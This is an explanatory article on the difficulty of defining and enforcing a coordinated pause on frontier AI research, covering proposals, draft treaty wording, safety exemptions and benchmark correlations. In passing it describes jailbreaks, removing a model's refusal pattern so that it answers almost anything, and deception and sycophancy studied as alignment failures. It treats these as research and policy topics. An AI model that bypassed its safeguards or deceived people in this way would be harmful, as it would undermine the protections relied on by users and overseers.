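# Why a coordinated pause on AI research is hard to define and enforce

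## What a coordinated pause would stop, and who has asked for one

In a coordinated pause on AI research, several developers or states temporarily stop a specified kind of AI work at the same time, under terms they have agreed on. Campaigners and lawyers often call this a moratorium. A ban, unlike a pause, has no planned end. Pacing slows the work without stopping it, for example by making developers wait a fixed time between models. Since 2023, scientists, campaigners, legislators and the heads of AI companies have asked for all three, mostly for frontier models, which are general-purpose systems at or near the highest capability reached so far.

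### How an AI system comes about

A modern AI model is a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. The model Ergo, which Amazon unveiled on 1 December 2026, has 1.1 trillion of them, as Phillips reported in *Call Me A Radical* (2026).

Making such a model takes chips, data and algorithms. Thousands of chips in a data centre do the arithmetic together. Developers measure the amount of arithmetic, or compute, in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single operation. Analysts compare stocks of different chips by converting them into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same computing speed. The data are text, program code, images and recordings. The algorithms are the design of the model and the procedure for adjusting its parameters. Developers can, to some extent, substitute one input for another. Better algorithms reduce the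 compute needed for a given capability, so a company with few chips may match what a rival achieved with a bigger data centre. Researchers call this improvement in algorithms algorithmic progress.

Training sets the model's parameters. In the first stage, pretraining, a program has the model predict the next piece of a text, compares the guess with what follows, and adjusts the parameters slightly so that the guess would have been better. It repeats this over trillions of pieces of text. The whole computation is called a training run. Post-training then refines the model. People supply examples of good answers, or the model attempts tasks such as programming problems and an automatic score is used to reinforce whatever led to success. Inference means running the finished model. The parameters stay fixed while the model produces an answer or, when it works as an agent, carries out a long task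 by writing and running code.

Inference used to come after AI research but is now part of it. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company was merging in May 2026. The company also tests each new model by having it speed up the code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster. These are Anthropic's own figures. People at the company still choose which problems to work on, but if AI systems took over that part too, they could design and build their own successors, which the field calls recursive self-improvement. This prospect motivates most of the proposals of 2026. It also complicates any pause, because a rule against large training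 runs would not by itself stop AI agents from spending the pause searching for better algorithms.

Much AI research is very different from training a frontier model. A university theorist may spend a year proving how much data a learning method needs, using only a laptop. Hospital researchers train models to find tumours on scans, and robotics laboratories train robot arms to grasp unfamiliar objects. Chip designers use machine learning to lay out circuits for faster chips, which everyone else then uses. A large open-source community works on open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters so that anyone with suitable hardware can run or modify the models. Willison (2026) describes a July 2026 open letter that defended this tradition and that Anthropic did not sign. These branches also constantly borrow from each other. Medicine and robotics also use the Transformer, the model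 design behind all current frontier models, and a theorist's improvement to it could lower the cost of the next frontier model.

### The proposals

The best-known early call for a pause is the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute published in the month OpenAI released its model GPT-4. The signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months and to use the time to write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. They said they were not calling for a pause on AI development in general. The precedents they named were human cloning, changes to the human germline and gain-of-function research (experiments that give organisms such as viruses new abilities). Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories in the first days, among them Elon Musk, the Apple cofounder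 Steve Wozniak and the heads of two AI companies, Stability AI and Conjecture. The institute's page now shows 31,810.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a 30-word statement with a different target. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, which the preamble describes as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The prohibition would stay in place until scientists broadly agree that development will proceed "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. Castanet's *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'* lists signatories as varied as the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the former national security adviser Susan Rice and the conservative commentator Steve Bannon. The newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, reported over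 50,000 signatures, and the institute's own count has since passed 134,000.

The signatories disagree about what they signed. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, wrote that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, described it as an unequivocal call for a global ban, in contrast to the temporary pause proposed in 2023. The wording partly supports both readings because it sets conditions for ending the prohibition but no date.

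On 4 June 2026, Anthropic wrote that the world would do well to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development" (quoted in Scientific American, *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*). The pause would give social institutions and alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend) time to catch up. The option would be used if AI began improving itself faster than society could manage the risks, according to Arab News' *Anthropic says AI labs need coordinated plan to halt development* (2026). Anthropic did not offer to stop alone, warning that rivals would race ahead (TechCentral.ie, *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development*, 2026).

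On 28 July 2026, employees of the frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*. They ask the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". One copy of the page shows 1,171 signatories, and Willison later counted 1,324. Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and senior people at Meta and Google DeepMind.

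The statement asks for the means to slow AI research, not for a slowdown now, and some signatories doubt that those means would work. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* quotes Danny Sawyer of Google, who considers deliberate pacing extremely difficult and possibly more harmful than helpful, but signed because he would rather have a plan than panic. OpenAI endorsed the statement but said pacing would be needed "at some point in the future", in a reply quoted in The Business Times' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*.

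On 29 September 2026, more than 60 civil-society organisations and experts demanded an immediate worldwide moratorium, according to the Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*. The full wording is in Media Rights Agenda's *MRA Joins IFEX Members, Experts in Call for Global Moratorium* (2026). Eight days earlier, 22 political leaders had signed a milder text, which Hindustan Times summarised in *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). They asked for mandatory testing and a possible UN institution, but not a pause.

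Amodei had already urged the industry to pace itself in a September essay. On 30 November he asked Congress to let the government halt development of a model that has become too powerful to contain easily, and to make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using their latest model to train the next, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. Hours later Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI wrote that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. On 2 December Senator Bernie Sanders told the Senate that AI was a national emergency. He plans to reintroduce a bill in January that would ban superintelligence and pause work on other advanced systems, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026).

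| Proposal | What stops | What triggers it | How long it lasts | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, March 2023 | Training of systems "more powerful than GPT-4" | No trigger; immediate start | At least six months | "All AI labs"; governments step in if the labs do not act quickly |
| Future of Life Institute, October 2025 | Development of superintelligence | Not stated | Until scientific consensus and public support exist | Not stated |
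| Anthropic, June 2026, in Arab News | Frontier development, slowed or paused | AI that improves itself faster than society can manage | Temporary, while institutions and alignment research catch up | Frontier developers, jointly and verifiably |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | Nothing yet | Not stated | Not stated | No developer; the request goes to the US government |
| Civil-society call, September 2026, in Media Rights Agenda | Development, deployment, sale and financing of frontier AI | No trigger; immediate start | Until five conditions hold | Governments, companies and investors |
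| Amodei's halt power, November 2026, in The Business Times | Development of a model too powerful to contain easily | A government decision | Temporary | Developers under US law |
| Amodei's waiting period, November 2026, in The Business Times | Use of the latest model to train its successor | Each new model | 60 to 90 days | Developers under US law |
| Altman and Brockman, November 2026, in Phillips | Progress past successive capability thresholds | Arrival at a threshold | Until the developer demonstrates safeguards | Developers, through shared standards |
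| Sanders's bill, in Common Dreams | Superintelligence (ban); other advanced systems (pause) | Passage of the law | The pause ends when new safety rules exist | Developers under US law |

*Pacing the Frontier*, the lab employees' letter, deliberately leaves the first three columns empty. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, attributes the letter's broad support to this, because people could sign without agreeing that it was time to slow down or on how much to slow. The superintelligence statement has two more serious gaps. It has no addressee, and its 30 words don't specify how close to superintelligence a project may come before the prohibition applies.

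Some of the table's filled cells are also incomplete. The 2023 letter gave a length in months, but no unit for "powerful" and no list of the "key actors" who had to take part. Anthropic's trigger compares the speed of self-improvement with the speed of society's response, and there is no agreed measure of either. The civil-society groups filled every column, but their definition of frontier AI depends on a model's "potential to cause severe or widespread harm to humans", which a developer and a regulator could dispute for almost any capable system. The groups want companies to cease development, deployment and sale, while their demand to governments covers development, financing and sale. One of their five conditions for ending the moratorium is a lasting prohibition of systems that nobody can reliably control, so part of the pause would become a ban.

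The proposals also interrupt different stages of the work. The 2023 letter concerns training, but leaves unclear whether post-training an older model until it beats GPT-4 would count. The civil-society groups' proposals would also affect inference, because a halt to deployment covers services that people already use. Amodei's waiting period is the most exact of the proposals and among the narrowest. In principle, it allows both training and public release, and restricts only the use of a finished model to make the next one.

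Vague terms cause trouble even when a single company pauses voluntarily. Amodei announced alongside his essay that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. The Business Times called this a delay to a release in one place and a delay to pretraining in another, while Common Dreams wrote that the company was halting development of its most advanced models. Those are three different commitments, and a rival deciding whether to reciprocate would need to know which one Anthropic had made.

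### The drafter's tasks

Anyone who wants to turn these appeals into a rule has to fill all the columns and then add some that the table lacks. A group of researchers attempted the whole job in a draft international agreement of November 2025. The work falls into roughly this order:

1. Define the research that must stop, in words that a laboratory can apply to a project before it starts.
2. Decide what may continue, such as safety research and medical models, even where the methods are the same as in the forbidden work.
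3. Set a limit that someone can measure, in FLOP, in chips, in test results or in some other quantity.
4. List who must stop, and decide whether universities, publishers of open-weight models and chip makers belong on the list along with the large companies.
5. Arrange for outsiders to check that the work has stopped, including work that a company or state would prefer to hide.
6. Give rival companies and states a reason to stop at the same time, since each of them gains if only the others do.
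7. Fix the penalties, and say who decides that the pause is over and on what evidence.

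## Writing the definition of the research that must stop

An agreement could limit the size of training runs without defining research. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes a limit of this kind and accepts that it would not pause AI development, because better data and algorithms would keep improving the models. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates that algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A model that needs 27 times the permitted compute today would fit under the limit after three years at the lower rate, or after about ten months at the higher one. Barnett concludes that governments would probably need some restrictions on research to hold AI back for more than a few months.

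It is hard to specify which research must stop. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk about a proposed treaty, Scher (2025) summed up the treaty's research rule as "you're not allowed to do AI research". The written version, published three months later, is much narrower. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) permits and even encourages AI research for medicine, climate modelling and robotics. It restricts only research that would bring artificial superintelligence (ASI) closer or make the agreement harder to verify. Scher and his colleagues all work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley.

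### Seven test cases

A definition is easiest to judge on concrete projects. These seven are hypothetical, but laboratories do work of every kind on the list:

- A university group invents a faster general optimiser. An optimiser is the procedure that decides how far to adjust each parameter during training, and the new one trains any neural network with 20% less compute.
- Biologists train a model that predicts the shape of a protein from its chemical sequence.
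- A car company builds a planner, the software that chooses a self-driving car's next manoeuvre.
- A start-up builds training environments for coding agents. These are simulated software projects with automatic tests, which AI companies use in post-training.
- Engineers write software that makes inference cheaper, so that the same chips can run twice as many copies of a model.
- A chip designer develops an AI chip that does the same arithmetic with less electricity.
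- Neuroscientists simulate a piece of mouse brain, neuron by neuron, to study epilepsy.

Suppose the parties to a pause want to stop general-purpose AI from becoming more capable and to keep their limit on training enforceable, but do not object to other work. They would want to stop the work on the optimiser and the coding environments, because both lead to better general models. They would also worry about the inference software, because it lets a company run more AI agents on research, and about the chip, because a data centre that uses less power is easier to hide. They would allow the work on proteins and cars, and would allow the work on the mouse brain at least until someone showed that it could lead to a new kind of AI.

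### Four ways to draw the line

The bluntest rule prohibits research in a named field. Legal definitions of AI already exist. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, revised its definition in 2023, and the European Union adopted almost the same words in its AI Act of 2024. Both describe an AI system as a machine-based system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs", such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. The protein model and the coding agent meet this description, and so does a spam filter. This breadth does little harm in the AI Act, because most duties depend on how risky a system's use is, and the Act exempts systems developed solely for scientific research. A pause that used the same definition would prohibit the research that the Act exempts.

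Scher and colleagues adapted the definition in their draft agreement from a US bill to protect AI whistleblowers. It covers any computational system that "performs tasks requiring cognition, planning, learning" or that acts in the physical, social or digital world. They call it "possibly too broad" and do not want it to apply to spellcheckers or image recognition. They made it broad because, if an agreement prohibited only machine learning, researchers might look for another route to superintelligence that the wording did not cover. The definition also differs in places from the one in the AI Act. If the car company's engineers wrote all of the planner's rules by hand, the software would still meet the draft agreement's definition because it plans, but the preamble to the AI Act excludes software that only executes rules written by people.

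Field definitions can also miss work that matters to AI only through its consequences. The inventors of the optimiser could publish it in a mathematics journal without mentioning AI. A keyword search for AI papers would then miss it, and might well return the mouse-brain study, because neuroscientists write about neural networks too. The number of people in the field also depends on how the field is defined. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers and that the top AI conferences attract about 70,000 people. The main hardware companies have around a million employees, and people with at least basic technical knowledge of AI number in the millions or tens of millions.

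A narrower rule would prohibit work by its purpose, such as all work that aims at ASI. Many AI companies openly say that they want to build systems that surpass humans at every cognitive task, but a company can quickly change its stated aim and continue the same experiments. The rule would also miss the inventors of the optimiser, who never aimed at ASI and want to make training cheaper for everyone.

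Arms-control law already contains a purpose definition with a similar weakness. A 1995 protocol bans laser weapons "specifically designed" to blind people permanently. Scher and colleagues point out that this wording does not prevent anyone from making such a device by accident. Accidents are a central worry with ASI because nobody knows how far present methods are from producing it. Their draft therefore has the parties assume that any developer who exceeds the training limits without authorisation is aiming at ASI. This makes the rule usable, but only by replacing the purpose with an observable activity.

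A drafter can also define the research by activity, prohibiting a kind of training or experiment regardless of its purpose. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) mentions a possible rule limiting program code to 5% of a model's training data, to keep developers from creating models that can automate AI research. An inspector with access to the data could measure that share.

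Most activities are harder to single out. The draft agreement defines a training run as any computation that optimises a model's parameters. That includes training a tumour detector at a hospital, so Scher and colleagues also need a limit on size, which misses small experiments. Scher cites an earlier study by Barnett, which found that researchers had developed about half of the algorithmic innovations in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with the computing capacity of fewer than eight H100 chips. A rule against experiments on general-purpose models would leave a different gap, because the university group could test its optimiser on a model that sorts photographs and publish the result, and an AI company could later apply the optimiser to a language model.

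The parties care about the result of research, a gain in general capability. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit training according to what the finished model can do, but nobody can confidently predict that before the model exists. Research affects capability less directly than training does. The optimiser's inventors produce a paper, and any gain in capability appears only when someone else trains a model with their method. Small tests are a poor guide to the size of that gain. Scher and colleagues report that practitioners see many ideas succeed in small experiments and fail in large ones, and that Gundlach and colleagues found that the benefit of several important innovations depends on the scale of training. A 20% saving at the university might disappear or grow in a frontier training run.

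Definitions based on results also tend to expand. Barnett wants governments to prevent "catastrophically dangerous" systems, including those that could substantially help to develop a harmful system or that someone could modify to do so. On a broad reading, this already includes a good coding assistant.

The table applies one version of each definition to the seven projects.

| Project | Do the parties want to stop it? | Field: "AI research" | Purpose: work aimed at ASI | Activity: testing new ways to train general-purpose models | Result: more general capability, or the same for less training compute |
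|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General optimiser | Yes | Covered, unless it counts as mathematics | Missed | Missed if the tests use only narrow models | Covered, but nobody knows until large tests |
| Protein-structure model | No | Wrongly covered | Left alone | Left alone | Left alone |
| Self-driving planner | No | Wrongly covered | Left alone | Left alone | Left alone |
| Environments for coding agents | Yes | Covered | Missed | Missed, since the start-up trains nothing | Covered once a customer trains on them |
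| Cheaper inference | Yes | Unclear | Missed | Missed | Unclear, since the model itself stays the same |
| More efficient AI chip | Yes | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed, since training takes as many FLOP as before |
| Brain simulation | Not yet | Unclear | Left alone | Left alone | Left alone until it succeeds |

The purpose definition allows every harmless project but misses all four that the parties want to stop. The field definition catches more of those four, but it also stops the work of the biologists and the car company. Defining the work by its result comes closest to what the parties want, but often no one can tell whether a project is covered until the research is over. None of the four definitions covers the chip research, so a drafter who wants to stop hardware research has to name it separately.

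### Article VIII of the draft agreement

Scher and colleagues wrote the most detailed attempt so far at a legal text, and Article VIII of their draft combines all four kinds of definition. Its first paragraph names machine learning and other approaches to AI as the fields concerned. Within them, it restricts only research that would "materially advance toward ASI" or undermine verification, the means by which each party gains confidence that the others are keeping the rules. The paragraph then lists four categories of restricted research:

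- better methods for training general-purpose AI, if they would "significantly increase" a model's capabilities in the direction of superintelligence or "dramatically reduce" the computing resources it takes to develop such systems;
- methods for spreading training over many sites, if they would make it possible to develop ASI outside monitored facilities, and training methods that people optimise specifically to evade the compute limits;
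- advances in the manufacture of AI chips or their components;
- the design of faster or more efficient AI chips.

The clause on training methods defines the research by its result, the words about evasion add a criterion based on purpose, and the clauses on chips name activities. Scher and colleagues included chips to help with enforcement. Parties can track AI chips largely because so few companies can make them, and a simpler manufacturing process would end that advantage.

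Paragraph 2 permits and encourages research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, materials science and robots for specific tasks, but only if the research "does not advance general cognitive capabilities". That condition is close to the test for the restriction itself, so a hospital team doing medical research must still convince the authorities that its methods would not improve general models. The examples of unrestricted research in the first paragraph raise the opposite problem. They include scientific discovery and industrial automation, so a company could describe an AI agent that runs machine-learning experiments as a tool for scientific discovery.

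Under paragraph 3, all restricted research is either prohibited or controlled, meaning it may continue under monitoring. The article contains no test for telling the two apart. That decision belongs to the Research Controls division of the Coalition Technical Body, the agency that would run the agreement from day to day. Scher's later paper (2026) uses "restricted research" to mean only the prohibited part.

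Paragraph 4 extends the prohibition to any assistance, encouragement or sharing of the research by parties, including funding, hosting, teaching or publishing it. Scher and colleagues want to prevent people from dividing a project among several countries so that none is responsible. Their example is a company in one country that hires someone in a second to operate chips in a third. This broader prohibition also means that any doubt about the definition affects more people than the researchers themselves. A lecturer who wants to explain the new optimiser to students, or an editor considering a paper about it, has to know how the agency has classified it.

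The last paragraph provides for changes. Every party sends a representative to the Research Controls division, which answers researchers' questions about where the boundaries lie. The division can also redraw them under a procedure in Article III. If waiting would create a security risk, the head of the agency can move the boundary of restricted research immediately. The change lapses after thirty days unless the agreement's Executive Council approves it. The council initially consists of the United States and China, and each has a veto. If an American laboratory discovered a promising new training method, the agency could therefore restrict it at once, but the American government could end the restriction after thirty days by vetoing its approval.

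### How much is "significantly"?

To follow Article VIII, a laboratory would have to decide whether its project advances AI "materially", increases capability "significantly" or reduces cost "dramatically". The draft gives no number for any of these words.

The word "dramatically" matters most for the optimiser. Scher and colleagues take the historical trend to be a threefold saving in compute each year, and cite an estimate that the Transformer alone reduced the necessary compute by a factor of 7.2. An agreement that judged each 20% saving separately might permit them all, since each is modest by comparison. Yet five in succession leave only 33% of the original compute, which is a full year of progress at the historical rate. The annual rate is also uncertain. A 20% saving equals about ten weeks of progress if the annual factor is 3, but less than three weeks if it is 60, the top of the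 range that Barnett cites.

Scher and colleagues attach a commentary to Article VIII that is stricter than the article itself. They write that the prohibition must cover "all research that might make AIs more efficient to train", along with all research that might make them more capable. The university group has to stop under that wording, although it has a good argument for continuing under the article.

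The start-up with the coding environments can argue that environments are data, while Article VIII restricts better training methods. Elsewhere the draft defines the methods behind frontier models broadly enough to include data generation, but Article VIII does not use the defined term. The start-up can also argue that programming is one application among many. Its opponents would reply that a model that programs better is also better at AI research, so the gain in general capability is significant. Scher acknowledges that an agreement "may find it challenging to define and classify data improvements". He suggests cruder rules that would be easier to apply, such as limiting the amount of AI-generated data or the subjects it covers.

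The inference software leaves a model's parameters unchanged, so it is hard to call it a training method, and the words "significantly" and "dramatically" don't apply. The commentary nevertheless counts better inference algorithms as progress that the prohibition should stop, with good reason. As Barnett explains, current reasoning models can become more capable by running for longer, and software that halves the cost lets a model run twice as long for the same money. Competent engineers could disagree about whether this would "materially advance toward ASI".

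Only the chip designer gets a fairly clear answer. The clause on chip design contains no adverb, so it appears to cover both a chip that saves 1% of the electricity and one that saves half. The designer could object that "materially", in the paragraph's opening sentence, applies to the whole list, and the draft does not settle the point. It also leaves the exact definition of an AI chip to a future annex, and Scher and colleagues concede that no clear line separates AI chips from other chips. In 2026 Scher listed chip design research only as something an agreement would "potentially" restrict.

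The clause on applications seems to protect the biologists, but they might invent a way of handling very long protein sequences that works equally well on long texts. The protein model would remain lawful even though the method behind it might significantly improve general-purpose systems. If the agency then prohibited work on the method, the biologists could publish their predictions but not explain how they had made them. The car company faces a milder version of the same problem. Another part of the draft lets the agency make exceptions for self-driving vehicles, and a planner that only steers cars hardly advances general capability. A model that learned to predict how any scene will unfold would be harder to defend as an application.

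The neuroscientists have to apply "materially" without any record of progress to measure against. Scher and colleagues want to be able to restrict brain-inspired AI and connectomics, the mapping of connections between neurons, if such work seems likely to lead to ASI. This approach has not yet produced a competitive system, so nobody can estimate how far one simulation of a mouse brain would advance it. The draft also requires each state to provide a secure way to report and contain discoveries that unexpectedly meet the conditions for restricted research. A group could therefore begin a lawful project and find at the end that it is not allowed to discuss the result.

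The follow-up papers from the same institute still do not define which research to restrict. In his 2026 paper, Scher lists 28 ways to check compliance with research restrictions but calls the choice of research to restrict "out of scope". Barnett writes that the exact scope "is not the focus of this work", and adds only that restrictions should ideally aim narrowly at general capabilities, so that people keep the benefits of safer kinds of AI. These omissions are reasonable because both papers deal with other parts of the problem, but it is hard to judge how well an inspector could detect forbidden research before anyone has settled what is forbidden. Scher notes that how easily inspectors could recognise restricted experiments from chip activity depends on the definition, and that most realistic definitions would not make it simple.

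### Delegation and the chemical weapons model

Vague words are common in law and can work. American merger law depends on whether a deal may "substantially" lessen competition, and courts have had more than a century of cases to define the word. Where lawmakers cannot wait for the courts, they often state a broad rule and leave the details to an agency. Scher and colleagues cite the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which automatically restricted all data on the manufacture of atomic weapons and let a new commission decide what people could safely publish. A US agency still makes everyday decisions about what is restricted. The Research Controls division would make such decisions for AI.

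The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, offers a more elaborate model. Its basic rule is that any toxic chemical counts as a chemical weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, medicine or research, and the type and quantity fit that purpose. Chlorine, which waterworks use every day, appears on none of the treaty's lists, yet anyone who fills a shell with it breaks the treaty. Because the rule depends on purpose, it also covers substances that nobody has invented yet.

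Three lists, called schedules, make the rule easier to administer by naming the chemicals that states must declare and open to inspection. Schedule 1 contains substances with hardly any peaceful use, such as the nerve agent sarin. Schedule 2 includes thiodiglycol, which is used to make both mustard gas and some inks. Schedule 3 includes phosgene, a poison gas of the First World War that factories now use to make plastics. The member states can change the lists. They added the Novichok nerve agents to Schedule 1 in 2019, a year after a former Russian spy was poisoned with one in Salisbury, England.

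A similar rule for AI, covering types and quantities as well as purpose, would solve part of the problem. It would suit the biologists well, because a moderate number of chips and a database of proteins clearly fit their stated aim. If the car company asked for ten thousand chips and a copy of the public internet, the authorities would have reason to ask questions. The draft agreement also contains a whitelist of approved techniques, and training runs above a certain size may use only those. A company that wanted to use the new optimiser in such a run would have to wait until the agency had added it to the list, and nobody would need to argue about whether 20% is dramatic. However, harmless or even safer techniques would have to wait as well. The whitelist also governs only the use of techniques in larger training runs, so it doesn't settle whether the university group may invent and publish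 a new one.

The comparison fails for the projects that matter most. Chemical inspectors can often infer purpose from type and quantity, since no peaceful purpose requires a factory to hold twenty tonnes of sarin. The optimiser looks the same whether its user wants a better translation program or a superintelligence. In his 2025 talk, Scher named this as one way AI differs from earlier subjects of arms control, because greater power makes an AI system both more useful and more dangerous. Developers' intentions are little help in telling projects apart, because most AI developers sincerely intend to make something beneficial.

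Training methods are also harder to list than molecules, because they have no fixed structure that an inspector can test for, as a chemist can with a drug sample. A method's inventor can change a few lines of code and claim to have a different method. An agency that describes a prohibited idea precisely enough for researchers to avoid it also explains the idea to everyone else. A vaguer description would reveal less, but would bring back the uncertainty that the list was supposed to remove.

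The Novichok agents were the first additions to the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules in more than twenty years. A list of AI techniques updated that slowly would be useless because algorithms improve so quickly. The draft agreement addresses this with a thirty-day emergency power, but lasting changes need the consent of both the United States and China. States that ban chemical weapons broadly agree on what makes them dangerous. Scher observed in his talk that no such agreement exists about AI, so the new agency would have to settle disputes about the danger as well as the wording.

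The agency would also have to classify a great many projects. Scher thinks tens of thousands is a reasonable estimate of how many people do research relevant to frontier AI. If 30,000 people each submitted one project a year, the agency would have to make about 120 decisions every working day. Scher thinks software could do much of the screening of research plans, but warns that the later effects of research are inherently difficult to predict.

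## Exempting safety research and useful applications

Most people who ask for a pause want safety research to continue during it, so that it can catch up. If safety researchers had to stop too, the dangers would be much the same at the end of the pause as at the beginning.

A drafter who wants to exempt safety research has to define it. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues leaves the definition largely open. Article VIII permits research on applications but has no matching clause for safety. Article IV mentions only "safety evaluations", as one of the activities for which the agency may allow larger training runs. A group that developed a safer training method could therefore break the agreement if the method also made models significantly more capable.

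### How safety work can raise capability

Developers use learning from human feedback to make a model helpful and teach it to refuse harmful requests. People compare pairs of answers and mark the better one. The developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer people would choose, and adjust the first model's parameters until its answers score well. People mark down wrong sums and programs that crash as well as insults and dangerous instructions, so the same training makes the model more useful for mathematics and programming. Even if a laboratory asked people to judge only harmfulness, it would still be building and refining a method that works for any goal. Companies use the same procedure in post-training to make better coding agents, with automatic tests of program code in place of the human judgments.

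Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a model. In a typical experiment, they record the numbers that pass between the model's layers as the model reads harmful and harmless requests, and look for a pattern that distinguishes the two. They then suppress or amplify the pattern to see whether the model's behaviour changes. Arditi and colleagues showed in 2024 that refusal in many chat models depends largely on one such pattern. Strengthening it can make a model harder to misuse, and deleting it produces a model that answers almost anything.

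Interpretability research takes longer to affect capability. Understanding how a model performs a task may help researchers design one that needs less computation to do it. In 2022, Fu, Dao and colleagues designed H3, an alternative to the Transformer, around abilities that interpretability researchers had studied in Transformers, such as recalling what followed a word when it appeared earlier. Most interpretability work probably has no such effect, but a regulator would have to recognise the exceptions in advance.

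Capability evaluation is meant to measure models, but it also helps developers improve them. Evaluators write tasks that would reveal a dangerous skill, such as finding weaknesses in software, and a program that scores the attempts. Developers can use the tasks and the program as a training environment, like those of the start-up in the previous section. Evaluators also try to get the best possible performance out of the model, since a low score from a badly instructed model would be falsely reassuring. They rewrite the instructions, supply tools and let the model work for longer. The better instructions and tools make the existing model more capable without any training.

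### What safety benchmarks measure

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured how far safety and capability overlapped in the models of that time. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, standard sets of test questions on subjects such as mathematics, logic and medicine. After putting the scores on a common scale, they used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores on which the models differed most. This combination accounted for about 71% of the variation between models, and they used each model's value on it as its capability score.

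They then ranked the models by capability and again by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 100% means the rankings are identical, zero means they are unrelated, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other. The correlation between capability benchmarks averaged 67.5%, and Ren and colleagues counted anything below 40% as low. In the table, a higher benchmark score always means a safer model.

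| Safety property | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of ethical norms | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Giving answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Supervising models that know more than people do | GPQA | 77.7% |
| Equal treatment of demographic groups | Discrim-Eval | 33.2% |
| Resisting jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) | Human Jailbreaks | −31.4% |
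| Not just repeating the user's opinion | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −87.5% |

Ren and colleagues found that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined largely tracked capability. They use the term "safetywashing" for presenting capability gains as progress on safety. A laboratory permitted to work on truthfulness could raise its TruthfulQA score by training a larger model, which the pause forbids.

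The correlations show that more capable models score higher on many safety tests, not that safety research makes models more capable. The choice of models may also have strengthened the correlations. The group included both a Qwen model with half a billion parameters and a Llama model with 70 billion, while frontier models are far more similar to each other.

Two measures of calibration can differ in how closely they track accuracy. A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Ren and colleagues found that among chat models, one common measure of calibration error had a correlation of only 20.1% with accuracy, while another, the Brier score, had a correlation of 95.5%. This is because the Brier score also depends directly on accuracy. If *c* is the model's stated confidence and *p* is the share of its answers that are right at that confidence, the Brier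 score is the average of (*p* − *c*)² plus the average of *p*(1 − *p*), and lower is better. The first term measures calibration, and the second shrinks as the model becomes more accurate. A model that is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, as is one that is always 95% confident and right 95% of the time, but their Brier scores are 0.24 and 0.0475. An exemption for "calibration research" would cover a project that lowered the Brier score only by making the model more accurate.

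Later results suggest that the overlap between safety and capability changes as models change. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.45 between capability and misalignment among 21 models, but only −0.16 when 19 more are included. Models with similar capability scores differed in safety depending on who had built them. Adjusted for capability, the developer's effect was 0.34 on one safety measure and 0.57 on another, where 0 means no effect. This is encouraging for supporters of an exemption, because it suggests that developers can make models safer in ways other than making them more capable.

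However, it does not give a regulator a reliable test. In the same study, half of the 22 models given a jailbreak test refused every request, so the test could not rank those models against each other. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) examines eight safety benchmarks and concludes that they do not measure a single property. Anyone basing important decisions on such scores would first need evidence that the scores predict how models behave in actual use, and very little such evidence exists.

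### When a capable model does the safety research

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner used a highly capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, as the researcher. The three, two of them at Anthropic, chose ten alignment failures, including deception, sycophancy and susceptibility to jailbreaks. For each, they picked a small open-weight model to repair, with roughly two to seven billion parameters.

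Four AI agents first surveyed the literature. Five others then worked on the same failure in parallel for up to 48 hours, reading each other's results. Each agent proposed a method, described it in a short paper before seeing any result, and trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one Nvidia H200 chip. A separate program measured how much of the gap between the original score and a perfect score each method closed. A rise from 60 to 80 out of 100, for example, closes half the gap. The program took the geometric mean of the results on three to five benchmarks, so a method had to improve every benchmark to score above zero overall.

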